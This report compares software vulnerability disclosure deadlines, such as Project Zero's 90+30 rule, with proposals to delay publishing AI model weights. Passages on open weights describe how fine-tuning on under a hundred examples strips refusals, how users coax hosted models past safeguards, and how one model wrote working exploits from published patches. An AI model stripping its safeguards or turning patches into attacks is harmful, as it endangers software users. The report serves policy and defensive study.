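# Software Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines as a Model for Delaying the Release of AI Model Weights

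## What are a disclosure window and a delayed weight release?

A disclosure window is the time between the private report of a software flaw and its publication. Security researchers commonly tell the software's maker about a flaw first, set a publication date, often ninety days away, and publish on that date. In a delayed weight release, a company finishes training an AI model but publishes its weights later. Until then, people can use the model only through a service the company runs, or not at all. Some AI developers and policy writers now cite the security practice as a precedent for delaying the release of weights.

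### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to dental clinics. A patient logs in and sees an appointment page whose address ends in 4417. Out of curiosity, the patient changes the number to 4418 and sees somebody else's appointment, with a phone number and treatment notes. The program checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the appointment they request is their own.

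The missing check is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Here the policy is that patients see only their own records. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, such as a short script that counts upward from 1 and saves every page it finds. A patch is a change to the code that corrects the problem, roughly as NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in its glossary entry *Update*. A line or two comparing the page's owner with the visitor would patch the booking program.

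CERT/CC also distinguishes a product from its instances. The company repairs the product once, but if three hundred clinics run the program on their own computers, each of those three hundred instances stays vulnerable until someone at the clinic installs the patch. The time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed is called the patch gap. If the company had run the program on its own servers and clinics had used it through a browser, one change would have protected them all that afternoon. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) notes that providers of this kind of service can often get a fix to most customers quickly, while makers of traditional software have to wait for users to act.

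Now suppose the curious patient is a security researcher. Posting the trick online would warn the clinics but also tell thieves about it, while staying silent would leave the clinics exposed to the next person who changes a number. The usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately first and the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that only the finder, the maker and chosen partners know the details. If the schedule includes a disclosure deadline, the finder publishes on that date even if the maker has fixed nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the ninety-day deadline.

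Vaibhav Garg and colleagues at the cable company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, recall an earlier period when researchers sometimes posted flaws directly to mailing lists, makers occasionally denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered the consequences. The older name for the compromise, "responsible disclosure", is still used. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* reserves it for cases where the finder sets the timetable and the maker has to adapt, and uses "coordinated" where the two negotiate a timetable. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" in general because makers and finders never agreed on whose behaviour counted as responsible.

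### Weights, hosted access and downloads

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To answer a question, a computer converts the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has about 120 billion weights.

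With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and receive only the answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. Without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, the new holder can retrain the model, combine it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to tools, and pass it on.

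Some arrangements fall between keeping weights private and releasing them openly. A developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's machines, or can restrict downloads to approved users. In this report, an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and training code.

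Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights, and a release delay postpones the benefits. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own premises, without sending patient files or company secrets elsewhere, and can adapt it to languages and trades that a large company might neglect. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which hosted access rarely permits. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Defenders, the people who protect software, networks or public health against misuse, can build the model into their own tools without depending on a supplier.

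### Why publication is permanent

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take those copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written. Taking a model off the site would make it harder to find but would not remove the copies people already had.

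Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can take them back. A developer who waits can still choose either option, which is the simplest reason to consider a delay. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this irreversibility is also why what a developer does before release matters much more for an open-weight model.

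Releasing the weights also ends the developer's ability to monitor use. A host can notice that one account has spent a week asking for help breaking into hospitals, and can shut it off. The developer of an open-weight model sees little more than a download count. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can neither detect a pattern of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source, so harm is harder to remedy even once it is discovered. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only if people adopt it, and someone who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to.

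Safeguards take two main forms. Filters sit outside the model and screen requests and answers, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. Refusals sit inside the weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests. Removing them takes fine-tuning, a short course of further training on chosen examples. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, the attacker does not have to write the examples, since the model will produce them if prompted in the right way. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make this difficult.

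When the American AI company Thinking Machines released its Inkling models in 2026, it assumed that refusals would not be a lasting safeguard once the weights were public. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then measured what those versions could do.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard than refusals, because fine-tuning cannot easily recover knowledge the model never acquired. However, a user can still supply the missing material along with the question. Hosting a model does not guarantee safety either. Users persuade hosted models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have also removed safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, but the host can still respond afterwards.

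The difficulty of running a very large model offers some temporary protection. Serving and retraining the biggest open-weight models takes expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with far less skill can then download.

### Two timelines

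CERT/CC divides the handling of a flaw into seven phases: discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Staged model releases have no standard list of phases, but the proposals and the few real cases roughly follow the order in the right-hand column.

| | A flaw in software | A model with delayed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | A researcher finds the flaw. | A developer finishes training the model. |
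| Private stage | The researcher reports it; the maker confirms it and ranks it against other work. | The developer tests the model and gives selected defenders hosted access. |
| Work before publication | The maker writes and tests a patch. | Defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems; the developer watches how people use the model and widens hosted access. |
| Publication | The finder, the maker or both publish the flaw, usually with the patch. | The developer publishes the weights. |
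| Afterwards | Users install the patch, and the flaw matters less with every installation. | Anyone can download, run and alter the model, for as long as copies exist. |

The Chinese developer Z.ai followed the right-hand order with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company first let security partners try the model in controlled settings, then offered broader hosted access, and finally published the full weights.

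The left-hand timeline ends naturally once the clinics have installed the patch, because the script that counts through patient records then retrieves nothing. Publishing the discovery helps bring this about, since the clinics learn from it that they have a patch to install. In the right-hand timeline, publishing the weights gives more people access to the model's abilities and doesn't fix any vulnerability. Any protection has to come from what other people did beforehand or manage to do afterwards.

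### The proposal and its difficulty

Under the proposal, the developer of a sufficiently capable model should first offer it only through hosted access, so that defenders can use it before others do, and publish the weights later, if at all. Thinking Machines likens this head start to the private period in which software makers prepare patches. Garg and colleagues use the same precedent to consider who should receive early access to models that are good at finding flaws, and who should decide. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to publish weights, cites earlier work by Arora, Telang and Xu, who derived the best delay for society between the discovery of a software flaw and its publication. Their calculation assumes that the software's maker spends the delay writing a patch.

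AI researchers also apply the disclosure norm more literally, to report faults in models to the companies that made them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a procedure for such reports in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *FLARE-AI*, that can send one report to several developers at once. In those cases the model is the faulty product and its developer repairs it, whereas a release delay may concern a model that works as its developer intended.

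The difficulty is that the ninety days are meant for repairing a flaw, and a model's dangerous ability may not be one. Suppose the new model can find mistakes like the one in the booking program, in almost any program, within minutes. Defenders would want the model for this ability, and no patch removes it from the weights while leaving it available to defenders alone. If the developer merely locks the weights away for ninety days, the booking program is as exposed on the last day as on the first. If the booking company gets hosted access during that time, finds the missing check and sends out a patch, the delay has helped fix the booking program, but the model is unchanged. Every other company whose software the model could break would have to do the same, including those that have never heard of the model.

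It is also unclear whom the developer should notify. CERT/CC faced a similar problem when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The usual procedure is to find the maker best placed to fix the fault. There was no such maker in this case, because the inventors of the method had not deployed it in anybody's product, and CERT/CC had no list of the companies that had. The problem would be larger for a model that can find flaws in most of the world's software, since thousands of organisations with different budgets and speeds would have to make the repairs, and some of the affected programs no longer have anyone maintaining them.

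## How does a ninety-day disclosure deadline work?

A disclosure deadline assumes that the software's maker can repair the flaw. Researchers started setting deadlines because many makers put off repairs they could have made, and had little reason to hurry while only they and whoever found the flaw knew about it.

### Why researchers turned to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the maker privately. According to a 2001 history by the security writer Bruce Schneier, carried by the Linux news site LWN, CERT/CC at first checked these reports, alerted the makers, and published the details once a fix was available. A maker could therefore avoid publication by never fixing the flaw.

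According to Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, companies ignored private reports, and some threatened the researchers with legal action. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed without giving the details, and companies called it "theoretical" until somebody used it to attack their customers. Companies started to fix flaws routinely only when researchers published everything. Schneier argues that a flaw hurts users far more than the company that sold the software, so the company treats it as a public relations problem and spends money on it when the publicity gets bad enough. Schneier is a strong advocate of publication, but Google, which makes a great deal of software itself, gives a similar account in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). According to Google, software makers were invoking "responsible" disclosure to postpone fixes,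 "sometimes for years", while attackers often found the same flaws with the same tools researchers used.

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a flaw to everyone at once. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how hackers of the 1990s used it to establish themselves as employable security experts. Its defenders argued that users needed to know immediately because attackers might already be using the flaw, and that embarrassment made companies fix flaws faster. Software makers disagreed, and in 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said that researchers were arming attackers (Schneier, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, 2001).

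The deadline was a compromise between private reporting and publication. The maker gets time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it, and the finder can still threaten to publish, which Schneier considers almost as effective as publishing. He adds that private reporting remains a good idea only as long as the threat is real.

CERT/CC adopted a deadline in October 2000 and announced it on Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software makers, later introduced a six-month deadline, its first. By then, about 120 of its reported flaws were waiting for a fix, and some had waited three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. The Google researchers who later formed Project Zero had let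 makers choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's published answers to common questions (2019).

### Four time limits

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publishing a flaw 45 days after it is first reported, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. In its experience, waiting indefinitely for a patch is also dangerous, because finders who see no prospect of orderly publication feel forced to publish on their own.

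The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days. It once allowed 180, and in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* it credits the cut with helping to speed up repairs. At the deadline, its *Disclosure Policy* provides for a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. If the maker's patch is faulty, the next deadline is shorter: 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are using or are about to use, 60 for other serious flaws where the first patch gives some protection, and 90 for the rest. If the maker cannot be reached, the initiative may publish an advisory fifteen business days after its first attempt at contact.

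Project Zero's 90-day deadline falls between these. Google (2015) called it a "middle-of-the-road" choice that seemed reasonable for the state of the industry. In 2010, Google had suggested 60 days as the upper limit for critical flaws in widely used software.

The shortest limit applies to a private mailing list for Linux distributors, the organisations that package the Linux operating system for users. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. Two weeks can be enough because much of the work should already be done. Anyone reporting a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for its fix before telling the distributors. Openwall admits only distributors with a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication, since slower ones would gain little from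 a few days' warning.

The 14 days and the 90 days therefore cover different work. A software maker that receives a report from Project Zero has to understand the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, while a Linux distributor often only has to package a patch that somebody else wrote. The starting points also differ within Linux. According to a proposed patch to the kernel's documentation, the period on the distributors' list starts with the first message, while any embargo by the kernel team starts on the day a fix is available. Anyone who uses one of these deadlines for another purpose needs to know what work is supposed to be done in that time.

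Organisations also differ on who may know the details before publication. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. The Zero Day Initiative may send protective filters to its parent company's customers on the day it tells the software's maker about the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses requests to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

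### How Project Zero changed its rule

Under its original rule, Google's Project Zero published a flaw on day 90 or once the maker released a fix, whichever came first. The rule caused a public quarrel in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before the planned patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later Google added a 14-day grace period for makers who say before the deadline that they will release a patch on a specific day within those two weeks. It also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US public holidays, and extended the 90-day policy to the rest of the company.

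In 2020 Project Zero began waiting until day 90 to publish details, even if the maker had fixed the flaw by day 20, unless both sides agreed on an earlier date. Willis (2020), writing for the team, gave two main reasons. First, makers had complained that details came out before most users had installed the patch. Under the new rule, a maker that finished sooner gave its users more time to install it. Second, the team was concerned that makers in a hurry might fix only the reported flaw and leave the underlying mistake, so that attackers could revive an old exploit with small changes. The full 90 days gave makers time to look for related flaws.

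A year later, Willis (2021) reported that the incentive to finish early had not significantly changed how long makers took to release patches, and makers still worried about users who had not yet updated. Project Zero therefore separated the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. Under the "90+30" rule, it publishes the details 30 days after the patch if the maker releases one within 90 days, and on day 90 otherwise.

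Willis called the extra time a slight regression and expected to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. Both numbers are multiples of seven, which makes a deadline less likely to fall on a weekend. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* still sets the periods at 90 and 30 days.

Flaws already under attack have a much shorter limit. Google's *Disclosure timeline for vulnerabilities under active attack* (2013) argued for seven days. If the maker had issued neither a patch nor advice by then, Google would support researchers who published details so that users could protect themselves, Computerworld reported. Project Zero applies the seven-day limit and may extend it by three days. Since 2021, if the maker patches the flaw in time, Project Zero also allows the 30 days for users to install the patch.

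In its latest change, a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero publishes the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis explained that many fixes were getting stuck between companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, but the phone's owner remains exposed until the phone company puts the new driver into an update. With an early notice, the phone company knows to start asking about the fix. Willis said that the notices contain nothing that would materially help an attacker find the flaw, but conceded that they bring unwelcome attention to makers that have no other companies waiting for their fixes. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but worried that notices with no indication of severity could cause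 needless panic.

### An example from the public table

As part of the trial, Project Zero publishes a table of the flaws it has reported. The version of 3 November 2026 listed nine flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, all with a deadline of 28 January 2027. One entry concerns Apple's image codecs, the code that turns image files into pictures on the screen. It gives the product, the two dates and a reference number, but no information about how the flaw works.

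The table below shows when the details of such a flaw would become public under three versions of the rule. The report date and the deadline are real, but the fix dates are invented.

| Apple releases a fix | Rule before 2020 | Rule in 2020 | Rule since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 (9 December) | From 9 December | 28 January | 8 January |
| Day 85 (23 January) | From 23 January | 28 January | 22 February |
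| Day 100 (7 February), in an agreed grace period | From 7 February | 7 February | 27 February |
| Never | From 28 January | 28 January | 28 January |

Makers disliked the 2020 rule because a later fix left customers less time to update before attackers could read the details. As the 2020 column shows, Apple's customers would have had fifty days after a fix on day 40, but only five after a fix on day 85. Under the present rule, they get thirty days in both cases.

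Under the present rule, fixing a flaw early can bring publication forward. If Apple finishes the patch on day 40, the details come out on 8 January, almost three weeks earlier than if it does nothing. By then customers have had the patch for a month, whereas publication on 28 January without a patch would leave them with nothing to install. If Apple uses the grace period and finishes on day 100, the details still come out on day 120, so customers have only twenty days to update.

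If Project Zero had found attackers already using the flaw, Apple's deadline would have been 6 November. If Apple had released a fix on that day, or within the three-day extension, Project Zero would have published the details on 6 December.

### The deadline as a commitment

If the maker asks for another month on day 90, publishing the flaw then could hurt the users the finder wants to protect, so a finder who decides case by case will be tempted to wait. Makers can foresee this, and if they expect the finder to give way, they can treat day 90 as the day to ask for more time rather than as a deadline.

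Project Zero deals with this by deciding in advance. Its first message to the maker includes the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline", followed by what will happen with and without a fix. On this view, the 2015 quarrel over two days was also about whether Google should make exceptions. If Google had waited for Microsoft's patch as a favour, the next maker could have asked for the same, perhaps with a longer delay. The grace period that Google introduced afterwards would have covered Microsoft's case, but under a written rule that had a fixed limit and applied to every maker.

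Project Zero reports only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that were unusually hard to fix. If a maker refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details at once and marks the report "WontFix". CERT/CC is more flexible and negotiates other dates when it thinks the public interest requires them.

The same terms are supposed to apply to all makers, including Google. The November 2026 table is some evidence that they do. It lists six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, of which one was Samsung's and five were in Google's Android and Pixel.

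A maker that misses the deadline faces bad publicity, worried customers and a patch to finish while attackers can read about the flaw. The threat can work because these consequences fall on the company that can write the patch. They may also distort the company's priorities. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, and responds that more researchers should set deadlines. By contrast, an AI developer that announces a release delay chooses the date itself, and no outside finder can publish the weights if the developer does nothing.

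Publication at the deadline is meant to protect users as well as to apply pressure. In a clarification to its 2010 proposal, Google described the 60 days as an estimate of when users would be better off knowing about a critical flaw, so that they could switch off the affected service or restrict access to it. Google said it did not intend the deadline as a punishment.

### The objection that deadlines expose users

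Microsoft put the makers' case in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), its response to the January quarrel. It said that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers were likely to suffer for it. It argued that most customers cannot defend themselves and wait for an update, so telling them about a flaw without a patch mainly helps criminals. Microsoft also said that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is available, but exploit flaws published before a fix far more often. It added that changing an online service is a different job from changing a ten-year-old system on which thousands of other programs depend. Microsoft wanted the finder to work with the maker until the patch is ready, though its own policy allows an earlier warning when a maker doesn't respond or attacks have begun.

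Project Zero replies that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes little difference to what attackers can do. Breaking into a modern phone or computer usually takes an exploit chain, which is several flaws used one after another, and a typical Project Zero report describes only one of them. Attackers skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have used a different flaw instead. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw run a growing risk of detection. Project Zero weighs this small short-term effect against the long-term benefit of makers patching faster. It also disputes that a flaw is safe while it stays private, because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers, although nobody knows how often.

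This is a reasonable answer for the flaws that Project Zero mostly studies, but it covers some others badly. Project Zero notes that opportunistic attackers wait for published flaws that take little further work to exploit, such as mistakes in a program's design or logic. The clinic booking program has that kind of flaw, and anyone who reads about it can use it immediately, without skill or an exploit chain. If the company misses the deadline, publication exposes patients at once. The case for publishing then rests on the pressure it puts on other makers and the chance that clinics will switch the program off.

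Google also sets deadlines for companies it competes with. Microsoft said in 2015 that it would not think it right to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish. Schneier said in 2025 that Google benefits when its findings reduce confidence in its competitors' products. Google treats its own software the same way, which answers part of this complaint, but it still chooses which products the team examines.

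Some free software maintainers now doubt embargoes for the opposite reason, that they may keep nothing secret. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, facing a flood of reports from researchers using AI to search for flaws, wrote to a public security mailing list that he was tempted to treat every flaw found this way as trivial for others to find, and to stop bothering with embargoes. Dahlman (2026) replied that how easily others can find a flaw depends on what the search cost. A small model on a desktop computer may find one flaw, while finding another may take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Dahlman also expected AI to speed up the reporting of flaws more than their repair. Dropping the embargo would not speed up the patches, and would interrupt the people writing them.

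## Have disclosure deadlines made users safer?

Software makers release patches sooner when a flaw is public or soon will be. It is harder to show that users end up safer, because publishing a flaw also informs attackers, and a patch only protects users who install it.

### Why makers patch late

The economic case for deadlines starts with who bears the losses from a delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a software maker chooses when to release a patch and how a public body, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep the flaw private.

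In a simplified version of their model, the maker releases the patch on day *t*. Producing the patch costs *C(t)*, which is lower for later days because rushed work takes programmers away from other jobs. Users lose *L(t)*, which grows each day the flaw stays open because an attacker may find it. The best day for society minimises *C(t) + L(t)*. But the maker bears only a fraction *s* of the users' losses, through lost customers and a damaged reputation, so it minimises *C(t) + s × L(t)* and releases the patch later than is best for society.

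The costs in this version of the clinic booking example are invented. A patch released on day *t* costs the company $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a patch on day 60 costs $60,000 and one on day 180 costs $20,000. Each day of delay causes $1,000 of losses, and the company bears a ninth of that. The combined cost of the patch and the losses is lowest if the patch comes out on day 60, but the company's own costs are lowest if it comes out on day 180.

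Now suppose a finder will publish the flaw on a set day, and that losses rise to $10,000 a day while the flaw is public and unpatched.

| Rule | Patch released | Cost of the patch | Losses from the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 180 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Publication on day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Publication on day 30 | Day 57 | $63,000 | $299,000 | $362,000 |

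If the flaw is published on day 60, the company finishes the patch on time, because taking one more day would save it about $1,000 on the patch but cost it about $1,100 in its share of the damage. If the flaw is published on day 30, the company finishes only three days sooner, because going any faster would cost it more than its ninth of the losses. The clinics are then exposed for almost four weeks to anyone who has read about the flaw, which in this example is a worse outcome than having no deadline.

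Arora, Telang and Xu showed that makers typically patch later than is best for society, and that the public body should shorten the private period to hurry them. They also showed that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. A deadline brings the patch forward only if the maker loses something when attackers harm its users (*s* is above zero).

### How makers have responded

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to test whether publishing a flaw speeds up its patch. They estimated that publication made a maker that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies that keep their code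 private.

This is the best direct evidence that makers respond to publication, but the flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in ways that also affected how quickly they were repaired. The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication.

The table below counts the flaws Project Zero reported under the threat of public disclosure after 90 days, grouped by when the makers fixed them. It counts fixes made during the 14-day grace period separately.

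| Flaws reported | Total | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in the grace period | Fixed later or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 | 238 | 60 |
| 2019 to 2021, fixed flaws only | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 | 9 | 5 |
| January to 5 August 2026 | 46 | 37 | 3 | 6 |

The first row comes from figures that Google Project Zero (2019) updated in July 2025, and the second from an analysis by Schoen (2022), a member of the team. The last two rows are counts from Project Zero's tables for its 2025 reports, as of March 2026, and from its *Reporting Transparency* page of 3 November 2026. The 2026 row includes only flaws whose 90 days had run out by that date.

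In the decade to July 2025, makers fixed 97% of the flaws by the end of the grace period. The share fell to 87% in both of the newest groups. These groups are small, and nine of the eleven flaws in their last column were in Google's own products, including three Pixel video driver flaws that each took about 200 days to fix. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how other companies now treat the deadline.

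The average time to a fix fell during the period Schoen studied, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. It had been about 80 days in 2018, and by the second half of 2025 it was back up to about 81. The 57 flaws from 2026 that makers had fixed by 3 November took an average of 48 days, but that average is skewed toward quick fixes because another 44 flaws were still open and within their deadlines. The average for fixed flaws in the table's 2026 row was about 50 days.

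These averages depend heavily on which products the team examines. FreeType, an open-source program for drawing fonts, fixed four flaws in 2026 within four days each, while Samsung's chip division took 89 and 94 days to fix two flaws in a graphics driver. Between 2019 and 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83. Schoen suspected that Microsoft had a long average and often used the grace period because it released most security patches on one Tuesday a month. A company with a monthly schedule can miss a deadline by days even when the patch is ready.

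It is hard to say how much of this speed the deadline caused. Google Project Zero says, without naming either company, that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates because of the policy. Schoen concedes that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as special because publication is a real risk and because they trust the team's work. A trusted team might get quick fixes without any deadline, and Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without one. Still, when Google's researchers let makers choose the date, many fixes took more than six months, and the later record is much better.

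### From a finished patch to a protected user

Part of the patch gap arises because open-source developers often put a fix into their public code before they release a version users can install. Schoen measured both steps for 75 flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the browser engine Apple uses in Safari. On average, the fix appeared in the public code 9 days after the report, and users waited another 37 days for a version containing it. For WebKit, the wait was 61 days. Project Zero treats a public code change as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study such changes. A maker can therefore meet its deadline comfortably and still leave users exposed for weeks.

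Installing a fix takes further time, and outsiders seldom know how much. Project Zero's 2026 table lists the first user device known to have received each fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws. Samsung fixed an earlier flaw on 7 October 2025, and the first phone that Project Zero knew to be protected, an S24 Ultra, got the fix on 28 October.

Attackers use this time. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, cites research by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since publication. On that pattern, a flaw attacked 100 times in the first month would have been attacked about 300 times after nine months. Attacks stayed fairly rare while only a description of the flaw was public, and increased sharply once someone released a tool for exploiting it. Rescorla also notes that large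 numbers of computers typically remained vulnerable months after a patch came out.

The most familiar case is WannaCry, a malicious program that spread through unpatched Windows computers in 2017. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that it struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. More pressure on Microsoft at that stage would not have helped organisations that had not installed the patch.

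### Does finding flaws leave fewer to find?

Rescorla doubted that looking for flaws and publishing them did users any good in the first place. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it with a patch leads to some attacks on people who are slow to install the patch, at a cost of *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability *p*. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the flaw comes to light and the public attacks follow anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

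*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because widespread secret attacks tend to be noticed and many people patch slowly after publication.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If a program contains few flaws, two searchers will often find the same one, and the rate of new discoveries should fall as the supply runs out. If it contains a huge number, the rate will stay level and rediscovery will be rare. Rescorla looked for a decline in a database of published flaws maintained by NIST. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, the discovery rate showed no clear downward trend as the software aged. Rescorla also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the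 years 1997 to 2000, only 1999 produced flaws whose discovery rate declined significantly. Even under assumptions chosen to favour publication, half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

Rescorla concluded that the data, which he acknowledged were poor, did not show a benefit large enough to justify the effort. The calculation also leaves out the main purpose of a deadline. Rescorla set aside the idea that embarrassment makes companies write safer software, because there was "no good empirical data" for it, and assumed that a patch is released when the vulnerability is published. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues later found evidence that publication affects how quickly a patch arrives, but whether it also makes companies write better code remains an open question.

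Later studies found more evidence of depletion. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tracked flaws in OpenBSD, an unusually security-focused operating system, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since the start of the study. There was strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than old code.

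Both programs are carefully maintained, so the result may not hold for an unaudited booking system written by one small company. The result still weakens Rescorla's suggestion that the supply of flaws might be practically endless. None of these studies separates the effect of deadlines from the effect of finding and fixing flaws.

### What AI changes after a patch

Until recently, users had some time to update after a patch was published, because turning the patch into a working attack took expertise that few people had. Xiao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers needed a month or more to do this for 16 of 25 flaws.

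In June 2026 the Anthropic team reported how much AI shortens this time. It gave several models the published fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox and 21 in the Windows kernel. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced working attacks for 8 of the Firefox flaws and 8 of the Windows flaws without human help. The first Firefox attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. The Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each in computing. The next best model produced attacks for two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones.

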